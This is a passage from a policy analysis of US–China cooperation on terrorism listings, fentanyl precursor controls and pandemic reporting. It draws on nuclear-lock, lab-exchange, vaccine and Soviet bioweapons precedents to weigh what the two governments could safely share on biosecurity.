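China has faced terrorist attacks. In 2014, for example, attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and the authorities blamed separatists from Xinjiang. But officials also treated ordinary religious practice and peaceful dissent as signs of extremism. From 2017 they detained Uyghurs, by many estimates a million or more, in camps that Beijing described as vocational training centres. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

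In late 2020 the United States removed ETIM from its Terrorist Exclusion List, which it uses in immigration cases. It said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. China objected angrily and maintained that the group was still a threat. Beijing could still cite the group's UN listing, which Washington had helped bring about and which remained in place.

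Beijing would very likely have built the camps without the American listing. But the listing made it easier to describe a campaign against a whole population as part of a shared fight against terrorism, and Washington took 18 years to withdraw even part of its endorsement. The known benefits were small by comparison. The two governments gained contacts and exchanged some information, but they have disclosed little evidence that the listing stopped an attack.

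A joint list of suspected bioterrorists would carry the same danger. American officials could avoid much of it by describing what somebody did and leaving out political labels. For instance, they could tell China that a customer used a false address to order a dangerous sequence, without agreeing that the customer's organisation is terrorist. They would still have to consider what Chinese police might do to an innocent customer, which would sometimes be a reason to withhold the name. Any shared list should expire unless somebody supplies new evidence.

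### Controlling fentanyl as a class

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic painkiller that became the main cause of fatal overdoses in the United States. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). At a meeting in December 2018, Xi Jinping promised tighter control of the drug and Trump agreed to postpone a tariff increase. China began controlling fentanyl-related substances as a class in May 2019.

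Controlling the whole class mattered because chemists can slightly alter a fentanyl molecule to produce a drug that isn't on a list of named substances. International monitors have counted 183 fentanyl-related substances with no known legitimate use, and laboratories could make thousands. Under a class-wide rule, the government doesn't have to discover each substance before controlling it.

The class-wide control nearly ended direct shipments, as China had promised. The State Department reported in March 2025 that American officials had detected almost no fentanyl arriving directly from China since 2019. But traffickers moved production to Mexico and bought the precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, mainly from China. American deaths kept rising until 2023, so the control didn't achieve what Washington wanted.

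### How cooperation became leverage

Both governments have repeatedly tied work on fentanyl to other disputes.

| Date | What China did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Suspended cooperation on drugs | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just visited Taiwan |
| November 2023 | Agreed to resume cooperation | Lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory |
| February 2025 | Protested, and later said tariffs had badly hurt cooperation | Imposed a tariff over fentanyl |
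| November 2025 | Restricted exports of 13 precursors to North America | Halved the fentanyl tariff to 10% |
| May 2026 | Restricted three more precursors, a week after a summit | Welcomed closer cooperation |
| September 2026 | Restricted two more around the time of another summit | Pressed for permanent controls |

China announced the suspension in 2022 along with other measures, including an end to talks on climate change and on legal assistance in criminal cases. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and treated Pelosi's visit as a violation of its sovereignty. U.S. drug policy had not changed. The suspension lasted about 15 months and mainly interrupted meetings, joint investigations and the exchange of information. China's 2019 law stayed in force, and direct shipments of fentanyl did not resume.

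The United States lifted a penalty for human rights abuses to restart counternarcotics cooperation with China. In 2020 the Commerce Department had restricted exports to the Chinese police's Institute of Forensic Science because of abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing complained that this hampered its work on fentanyl. The department removed the institute from its blacklist just after Xi and President Joe Biden met in California in November 2023.

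The two countries then set up a working group. The White House (2024) summary of the group's July 2024 meeting lists coordination between police forces, money laundering, faster controls on new drugs and information on emerging threats. China announced controls on more precursors soon afterwards. John Coyne of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute called the new controls "little more than a public-relations stunt" because many other chemicals useful for making drugs remained unregulated (Michigan Public, 2024).

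When Trump returned to office, he imposed tariffs on China, citing its alleged failure to stop suppliers of fentanyl precursors. In October 2025 he agreed to halve the tariffs, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China had committed to halting the flow of precursors. FBI director Kash Patel, who had just visited Beijing, said Trump had "shut off the pipeline", according to The Star's *US outlines agreement with China to curb fentanyl chemicals as tariffs ease* (2025). But in Manufacturing Business Technology's *China Announces Restrictions on Chemicals After Deal with Trump on Fentanyl Tariffs*, Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution says Beijing had essentially agreed to restart what it was already doing in late 2024.

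Henrietta Levin, a former China director at the National Security Council, made a similar complaint to Reuters. She said that China had sold the United States cooperation on drugs at least three times in a decade, according to Mediafax's *Trump încearcă o tactică veche cu China în privința fentanilului*. She still thought the new working group could produce results.

In January 2026 the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security established a working group on drugs. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's announcement *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China as Homeland Security Task Force Works* (2026) credits the group with helping to break up a network that supplied synthetic drugs to American prisons. Chinese police arrested 21 people, closed four manufacturing sites and seized 475 kilograms of synthetic cannabinoids. American prosecutors had charged two of the suspects in Texas, but China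 arrested them in China, so neither country had to let foreign police operate on its territory.

The case was about drugs other than fentanyl, though political statements can give a different impression. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), apparently the text of a White House fact sheet, says that China arrested 21 citizens over precursor chemicals for drug producers in North America. These seem to be the same arrests.

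China's own figures suggest a wider campaign. MLex's *China highlights drug crackdown as Trump presses Beijing on fentanyl precursors* (2026) reports 29 criminal cases and 157 detained suspects since the start of 2025, and the seizure of 27.7 tonnes of precursors that weren't yet controlled. Beijing is selective about when it publicises such work. Slodkowski reports that its first widely publicised arrests of precursor traffickers in years came just after trade talks to prepare for a summit. The arrests can be genuine even if the timing is political, but American officials have to ask whether they will continue when no summit is planned.

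China kept adding controls after the US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariffs in February 2026, which is encouraging because Beijing no longer needed to bargain for relief from those tariffs. But it still wanted a trade truce and fewer restrictions on chips, so it may have been bargaining for those instead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and pledged more cooperation on drug controls, according to the Chinese summary described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's condition that this cooperation rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Under that condition, Beijing could suspend cooperation again if it finds Washington's actions disrespectful.

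### Did the cooperation save lives?

American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell from a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,393 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Chinese cooperation caused much of this 52% fall, that cooperation would be one of the most valuable things the two governments have done together.

The main evidence for a Chinese role comes from *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, which Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit. Reports of fentanyl shortages rose in mid-2023, when deaths began to fall, and the drug's measured purity later dropped. Deaths also fell in Canada, which gets precursors from China too but has more lenient drug policies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).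 The researchers concluded that supply had suffered a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. If purity drove deaths, they argue, the two should also have risen together. Measured purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, from 12.8% to 25.8%. Over the same months the death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose only in the West. Purity and deaths did fall together over the following year, but so did many other things. Deaths tracked inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which causes overdoses, more closely than they tracked purity in the *Science* paper.

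The purity figures may also be misleading, because the DEA told its laboratories in 2023 and 2024 to focus on large wholesale samples, which tend to be purer. The fall in deaths may also have other explanations. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* suggests that fewer people were at risk, partly because doctors had prescribed fewer opioids for years, and cites a model that had predicted a peak in 2023.

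Criticism by Dasgupta and colleagues weakens the evidence from purity more than the reports of shortages, and they still list changes in the drug supply among the possible causes of the fall in deaths. A disruption in supply probably contributed to the fall, and action by China is a plausible reason for the disruption.

Overdose deaths began falling in mid-2023, while China's suspension of cooperation was still in force and months before the November summit. Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) presents the *Science* paper as a sign that diplomatic pressure worked better than decades of street-level arrests, but the resumed talks can't have started the fall. China may have acted on its own before then, or something else may have caused the fall. Cooperation could still have helped to keep deaths falling. The Congressional Research Service cites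 a DEA assessment that some Chinese chemical companies now hesitate to export controlled precursors, and that many producers in Mexico may be struggling to get them.

According to the Russian state news agency Prime, Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that seaborne deliveries of fentanyl to the United States had fallen by 97%. Even if that figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of the effect of China's precursor controls, since producers in Mexico now make most of the fentanyl that reaches the United States.

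Any gain may also be temporary. Earlier limits on precursors often worked only briefly because producers found substitutes, according to *Study* (Driscoll, 2026), a University of Maryland summary of the *Science* paper.

### How biology differs

Control lists could work for biology much as they have for drugs. The United States and China already control many of the same pathogens, and each could add new ones under its own law. Such lists could cover whole classes, as China's 2019 control of fentanyl-related substances did. A ban on individually named drugs misses new variants, and a DNA supplier that checks only for close matches to known sequences can miss altered ones, as Microsoft showed with redesigned proteins. A rule that also covers sequences with a dangerous function is harder to evade, though biologists can't always tell what an unfamiliar sequence does.

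Public notices are riskier for biological materials than for drug ingredients. In May 2026 China publicly warned its companies that criminals might divert eight chemicals, some of which can be used to make fentanyl. Mexican producers presumably knew about those chemicals already. But a terrorist might learn something new from a similar notice about unlisted biological materials, so governments would sometimes have to warn suppliers privately.

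Warnings about suspects could also extend to biological threats, but existing practice may not be enough. The American duty to warn applies to credible and specific threats, and the early signs of a biological plot may be neither. A single strange DNA order is more likely to come from a careless student than from someone planning an attack. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on a lower threshold for biological threats and on who should receive the warnings.

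Beijing might have less leverage over biosecurity than over drugs, because a contagious disease would also threaten China. Fentanyl kills far more people in North America than in China, and Chinese officials argue that American demand is the real problem, so Beijing can treat stopping precursors as a favour and ask for something in return. It would be tempted to do the same with any biosecurity practice that mainly protects Americans, and Washington could likewise withhold something that China wanted. Laws that each country enforces at home are the least vulnerable to this bargaining, since China kept its drug controls in force even when it suspended meetings with the United States. A channel for urgent warnings is the most vulnerable, and the two governments should agree to keep it open whatever happens over Taiwan or trade.

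The larger difference is how soon anyone can tell whether cooperation works. At the peak, fentanyl and similar drugs killed about 6,500 Americans a month. A measure that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save about 650 lives a month, and officials could see the change in the data within a year or so, even if they disagreed about its cause. Partial success also helps, because every shipment police stop can save lives.

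Outbreaks don't provide this kind of evidence. Suppose, using the same invented numbers as before, that a shared practice cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate outbreak from 0.10% to 0.08%. The chance of a century without one would rise from about 90.5% to 92.3%, so a century without one would be almost no evidence that the practice had worked. A single failure could also outweigh many successes, because a released pathogen can reproduce and spread, unlike a missed shipment of fentanyl.

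Officials would have to rely on indirect measures, such as the share of suppliers that catch test orders or how quickly a rival government answers a practice warning. These can show whether people follow a procedure, but not whether it would stop a determined attacker. They would also give leaders some figures to cite in defense of cooperation when relations deteriorate. Without them, a government could abandon biosecurity cooperation for years and see no increase in harm until an outbreak began.

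## Precedents: nuclear safety, disease control and biological weapons

A government that warns a rival about terrorists or traffickers helps it against a common enemy. But governments themselves hold nuclear and biological weapons, so advice on safety can also strengthen a rival's arsenal. Even so, the United States helped the Soviet Union guard its nuclear warheads during the Cold War, and scientists from the two countries fought polio and smallpox together while the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

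### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It guards against thieves and officers acting without orders. President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962. An unauthorised Soviet launch could also have started a nuclear war, so American officials wanted Moscow to have similar locks.

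In *Keep your enemies safer*, published in the European Journal of International Relations in 2024, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why Washington shared permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with one rival but not with others. The Kennedy administration told the Soviets that PALs existed and what they did, but kept the designs secret. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Early PALs were fairly simple, so Soviet engineers who knew the idea could work out the rest. The Soviet Union did later fit locks to its weapons, though it is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed.

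*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the United States refused a Chinese request for help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's Lop Nur test site as a private citizen in the early 1980s and took his hosts' request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. The legal argument looks weak, because the treaty mainly forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state. American secrecy laws on warhead design were probably a bigger obstacle.

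The same problem arose after the attacks of September 2001 with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, but had not shared PALs. American officials worried that sharing them might break the law and reveal too much about how their own weapons worked. Pakistani officers feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

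Ding attributes the difference mainly to the complexity of the technology. Later PALs were closely tied to the design of the warhead, so an engineer could hardly help a foreign colleague fit one without discussing the weapon itself. Much of the necessary skill is also hard to write down and comes from working side by side. Ding concludes that rivals can share a simple safety technology by explaining the idea, but that sharing a complex one requires experts who already know and trust each other enough to discuss sensitive matters without giving away secrets. American scientists had built more of that trust with Soviet scientists than with Chinese or Pakistani ones.

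Ding has only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. McNaughton spoke two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when fear of an accidental war was unusually strong, and the Soviet arsenal was far larger than China's or Pakistan's. Still, political hostility can't be the whole explanation, because Washington helped its main enemy, the Soviet Union, and refused to help weaker states.

RAND uses the history of PALs to argue that the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer. Ding's distinction also applies to biosecurity. A written capability threshold resembles the PAL of 1962, because a Chinese developer can apply the idea to its own model without American help. A filter closely integrated with one company's model is more like a later PAL, because engineers may have to examine the model to install the filter properly.

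### Exchanges between nuclear laboratories

China got American help guarding nuclear material through contacts that scientists had built since the 1970s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, took part in many of these contacts. Yang Fujia, a physicist with close ties to China's weapons programme, arranged Agnew's trip and several others. In June 1990 he brought five Americans to Lop Nur. His colleagues knew that only two were weapons scientists, and the other three had links to American intelligence.

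The Americans gained from this access. Agnew took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that information about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's nuclear tests more precisely. When Chinese scientists asked to see the American test site in Nevada, the Department of Energy refused.

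In July 1994 the State Department approved a formal exchange programme. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces the programme to a State Department request that month, but Hecker objects that it grew out of more than a decade of contact between scientists, which fits Ding's argument. Hecker had wanted to include basic science and the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited the exchanges to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards (methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material). Officials from six parts of the government supervised the exchanges. In June 1998 the partners spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine safeguards methods into a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

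The exchanges were over a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a House committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, which is used on submarine missiles. Beijing denied any nuclear espionage and said ample information was available from open sources. The Arms Control Association notes that some of the committee's members questioned its conclusions. American agencies and Congress then discouraged contact with China, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories.

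An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah accepted part of the charge. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its development of future weapons. It thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, which it noted could be valuable for safety.

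None of this shows that the exchange programme leaked secrets. The Cox report suggested that scientists had met without proper controls. Marco Di Capua disputes this in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, saying elaborate controls were in place from the beginning. The FBI investigated a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling nuclear weapons information, and Hecker considers his security violations egregious. Di Capua and Hecker both had reason to defend the laboratories. But a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence of the W88 theft in 1995, and the programme's joint projects didn't begin until 1997, so those projects can't have been the source. Earlier visits could have been the source, but nobody has shown this.

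The two sides failed to restart the exchanges because they could not agree on the wording of a letter. In 2004 Hu Side, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, told Hecker that he wanted to resume work, but that the general in charge required Washington to state that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Hu said the Cox report had hurt Chinese scientists too, because many Chinese people believed it and concluded that the country's celebrated weapons pioneers had stolen their achievements.

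Work with civilian institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities with large amounts of radioactive material. Hecker's Chinese colleagues had at first seen nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them to prepare for it. He believes the civilian work also improved security at military sites, but admits that nobody can be sure how much, because the Americans had lost direct contact with those sites.

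Hecker's account also gives some reasons for caution. While he and four colleagues were visiting China's main weapons institute in October 1994, the institute tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without telling them. The Americans had learned a great deal about their hosts but were unaware of the test. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose history Hecker cites, it helped China develop more advanced warheads.

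Hecker thinks Chinese scientists were less interested in specific secrets than in how American laboratories organised research, trained people and kept weapons reliable without testing. China later rebuilt its weapons institute along similar lines. This suggests that procedures are not always safe to share, because knowing how to run a good weapons laboratory may be more useful than a stolen drawing. Most biosecurity procedures carry less of this risk. A weapons designer would learn very little from a form for reporting a missing vial. A long stay at a leading biodefence laboratory is riskier, because a visitor could learn how its scientists think.

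China's weapons institutes kept working with Russian ones after the Americans left, so the US refusal to cooperate did not isolate China either. The Chinese and Russian institutes had worked together since about 1992, mostly on science relevant to weapons.

### Polio and smallpox

Cooperation on the polio vaccine was much easier because neither side had to reveal anything about a weapon. In the 1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin developed an oral vaccine from weakened live virus. He had trouble testing it widely in the United States, where many children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. The Soviet Union had growing polio epidemics and too little vaccine. Sabin gave his strains to the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov, whose institute made the vaccine and organised mass trials with other Soviet scientists.

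Soviet doctors gave Sabin's polio vaccine to more than ten million people in 1959 and tens of millions more the next year. Some American scientists doubted the reports, so WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann, a polio expert at Yale, to examine the work. She found it sound, and her report helped persuade the United States to license the vaccine. The United States contributed the vaccine, the Soviet Union tested it on a scale the Americans could not, and an outsider could check the results.

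The campaign against smallpox lasted longer. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed worldwide eradication at the WHO's assembly in Minneapolis in 1958. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided money and staff. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified campaign that began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing perhaps two million people a year. The campaign continued despite the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, partly because governments could see the disease disappearing from one country after another. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in 1977.

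The Soviet military was also preparing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, says in his memoir *Biohazard* that the programme used a strain that Soviet doctors had collected while helping to fight an outbreak in India. Outsiders can't confirm every part of his account, but if he is right, the Soviet government used the same mission to save lives and to improve a weapon. Eradication then made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox.

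The United States would still have made a terrible mistake by staying out of the smallpox eradication campaign. The campaign saved millions of lives and gave the Soviet Union little it lacked, since the country already had smallpox at home and could have made a weapon without American help. But Americans could not tell from the sincere work of Soviet doctors what the Soviet military was doing.

### China, SARS and influenza samples

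Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002. Officials hid its extent for months, until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. The disease killed 774 people worldwide. China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing, then spent heavily on disease surveillance.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) placed staff in Beijing and supported a programme that trained Chinese outbreak investigators. In 2005 the two governments agreed to cooperate on new infectious diseases. This cooperation helped in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China. Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on the day the government announced the first cases, and the CDC had a sample of the virus within two weeks.

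This cooperation had weakened well before COVID-19. The New York Times reported in 2018 that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year, despite repeated requests. Reuters found in 2020 that the United States had cut its CDC staff in China from about 47 to 14 since early 2017. An American adviser working inside China's disease-control agency left in July 2019, and the US CDC did not replace her. Had she stayed, she might have heard about the new pneumonia in Wuhan before the public did, though national officials in Beijing seem to have struggled to get the facts from Wuhan themselves, so she might also have learned nothing.

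Disputes over influenza samples can be about access to vaccines as well as secrecy. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after it learned that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia feared that its people wouldn't be able to afford the vaccine. After four years of talks, WHO's members agreed that companies using its influenza network would contribute money and reserve some vaccines or other products for countries in need. Indonesia's complaint was fair, but withholding samples made it harder for scientists to track how the virus was changing.

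### What China told the world about COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019, and commercial laboratories in China had identified a new coronavirus by the end of the month. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a public notice and other open reports. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues, and health authorities told laboratories not to publish results without permission.

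Several Chinese laboratories had the full genome of the new coronavirus by the first days of January 2020. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai completed its version on 5 January, but it wasn't public until 11 January, when Zhang let an Australian colleague post it online. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. They later declined to give WHO's investigators the raw data on the earliest patients.

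China still acted faster than it had with SARS, and vaccine developers began work within days of receiving the genome. Some of the confusion was genuine, because doctors can't immediately tell how a new disease spreads. But the delay in releasing a finished genome had no medical justification. It lasted only a week or two, but infections were then doubling roughly every week or faster.

Genomes and case numbers differ from most of the dangerous items on earlier lists. Vaccine developers and doctors need them urgently, and withholding them protects few defences. China withheld them mainly to control what people heard. A government that treats outbreak news as politically sensitive may therefore delay the information that is safest and most useful to share.

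### The International Health Regulations and why states delay

The International Health Regulations, in the version that took effect in 2007, bind 196 parties. A government must assess a worrying event within 48 hours of learning about it. The regulations give four questions for judging whether other countries need to know:

1. Is the public-health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
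3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require notification. The duty applies whatever the cause, so a government must report even if it suspects an attack. WHO may also ask a government to confirm press reports. But it can't enter a country without permission or fine a government that lies, and the regulations don't clearly require governments to hand over virus samples.

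Governments delay reporting outbreaks partly because reporting them honestly does immediate harm to their countries. South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Local officials may also delay reporting because they fear their superiors more than they fear WHO.

Reporting an outbreak can be a loss for the country that does it even when the world as a whole gains, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an unexplained cluster of illness has a 5% chance of becoming a serious epidemic, and reporting it would cost the country 10 units in lost trade and tourism. If the epidemic came, early reporting would save the country 100 units and everyone else 300. The country's expected gain is 5 units, less than the cost, so a government that considers only its own country's interests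 would not report it. The expected gain for the whole world is 20 units, twice the cost. Compensation for lost trade, or a promise not to close borders without good evidence, could make reporting worthwhile for the country by bringing its cost below 5 units.

The United States and China could make such a promise to each other about early warnings. Neither would keep it in every case, since a president may have to close the border if a disease looks deadly enough. But each government would have more reason to warn the other if it expected a few days of private consultation before any restriction than if it expected an immediate ban.

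### The Pandemic Agreement and the two countries in late 2026

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries can't sign it yet because they haven't finished its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. The annex is meant to ensure that countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. They still had no final text after two more weeks of talks in November and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

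The main dispute resembles Indonesia's. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developed countries want pathogen data shared quickly, in some proposals even with anonymous users, and have resisted requiring every user to sign an enforceable contract. Developing countries refuse to share data without a guarantee of vaccines in return. The scope is also unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a draft that left open whether to exclude influenza viruses. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

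Anonymous access to sequence data could also be a problem for biosecurity. A scientist in a poor country could download a sequence without paperwork, but nobody could tell who else had downloaded it. Registration would help, and developing countries already want it so they can tell who owes them something in return for using the data.

The United States is outside these talks. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after it gave notice, and it has rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations. China supported the agreement and in May 2025 promised WHO an additional $500 million over five years, although a country can fund WHO generously and still withhold data about an outbreak.

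The American withdrawal from WHO doesn't have to end all formal duties to report. Liechtenstein and the Holy See are parties to the health regulations without being WHO members, so the United States could also follow the older version of the regulations as a non-member. But American experts have lost their seats in many of the meetings where they would have met Chinese colleagues, and Ding's study suggests that these relationships matter when rivals later need to discuss something sensitive.

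### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, an organisation that made civilian products and served as cover for work on weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), estimate that the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders apparently believed, or found it convenient to believe, that the United States was also violating the treaty.

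An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military site, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors presented this story to American scientists in the 1980s, and Matthew Meselson, a respected Harvard biologist, found it plausible. In 1992 he was able to investigate in the city. He and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site, and that animals had died farther along the same line. Friendly contact between experts had helped spread a false story, which was corrected after investigators gained better access.

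Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British teams visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. Alibek went on the return visit to American sites that December. He says that he saw no sign of a weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted a report that there was one. Even an honest inspection may therefore fail to reassure a government that has already made up its mind.

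Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty took effect, and ordered an end to it. In September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's civilian biological sites, and then military ones. They carried out several civilian visits in 1993 and 1994. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, later described how Russian hosts disputed what their equipment had been for, while Russian visitors made accusations about a disused American plant owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the visits stopped. Russia's main military biological laboratories stayed closed to foreigners. The State Department still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

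A visit to a biological site that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a country has no weapons programme, because the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can clean it in a few days. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that a country has a secret programme, and that a visit would have a 20% chance of exposing it if it exists. After one visit that finds nothing, the official's estimate should fall only to about 26%, and after four, to about 15%. This assumes that every visit gives inspectors a new chance of finding the programme. If it is in military buildings that they can't enter, a dozen more visits to vaccine factories should barely change the estimate.

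### Sharing defensive knowledge with a state that might be cheating

The Soviet case shows that a state can sign the Biological Weapons Convention, help to eradicate a disease, host foreign scientists and still run a weapons programme. American officials likewise could not infer from China's cooperation on DNA screening that it complies with the treaty. American suspicions about Chinese military research, and Chinese suspicions about American laboratories, will probably outlast any exchange of biosecurity practices.

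A sensible precaution is to assume that the recipient of each item has a secret weapons programme, and then ask whether sharing it still makes sense. Sharing rules on screening DNA orders does. A government with weapons laboratories can make its own DNA, so the rules would not help those laboratories, but they would still stop a terrorist from using a commercial supplier. Sharing early outbreak reports and freezer locks also makes sense under this assumption, but sharing a list of the pathogens that American detectors miss clearly does not.

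Deciding whether to share vaccines is harder. Vaccines protect the public from natural outbreaks, and refusing to share one could lead to many deaths. But a state that planned to use a disease as a weapon could vaccinate its own soldiers first, and detailed data on how well the vaccine works might show which variants would defeat it. The benefits of sharing far outweigh the risks when a disease is already spreading. If a vaccine targets a pathogen that exists only in laboratories, the two governments might publish that it works but keep its weaknesses private.

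After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid former weapons scientists in Russia to do civilian research. The payments gave them a reason not to sell their skills to another government or a terrorist group, and gave Americans some access to their institutes. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, warned that the payments could also help preserve weapons expertise. The programme was still a reasonable risk, because unemployed weapons scientists were an immediate danger and already had the knowledge. China's biologists are well employed, so this argument for paying or training a rival's specialists hardly applies to them.

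Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention complicates a policy of secrecy because it commits members to the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and information for peaceful purposes. Chinese officials have often cited it against Western export controls. Each country has room to decide what counts as peaceful, but a government that refused to share even harmless safety practices would have trouble claiming to respect the article.

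### Conditions for success and failure

| Case | What one side gave the other | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|
| PALs and the Soviet Union | The idea of a lock | Soviet engineers could build their own |
| PALs and China or Pakistan | No locks | The technology was close to warhead design, and there was less trust between experts |
| Nuclear laboratory exchanges | Methods for guarding nuclear material | Civilian work survived, but spying charges ended work with weapons institutes |
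| Polio vaccine | Vaccine strains and trial results | Each side needed the other, and an outsider checked the results |
| Smallpox eradication | Vaccine, money and staff | Everyone could see the disease retreating |
| Outbreak reporting | Case numbers, genomes and samples | The country that reports pays first |
| Visits to former Soviet sites | Access to civilian buildings | The military buildings stayed closed |

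Most of the successes benefited the side that shared, even if the recipient was dishonest in other ways. A lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer whatever Moscow was planning, and immunizing children against polio threatened no one. The visits of the 1990s were different because their whole purpose was to establish whether Russia was telling the truth, and Russia could prevent that by denying the visitors access.

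Success also depended on how much the receiver could do alone. Soviet engineers needed only the idea of a lock, and Chumakov's institute could make the vaccine once it had the strains. A scandal could much more easily stop projects that needed constant contact between weapons specialists. Prior acquaintance helped the American and Chinese laboratories get started, but a single congressional report ended their exchanges after two decades. A biosecurity practice that Chinese institutions ran by themselves, as they do China's drug controls, would be less vulnerable to the next crisis.

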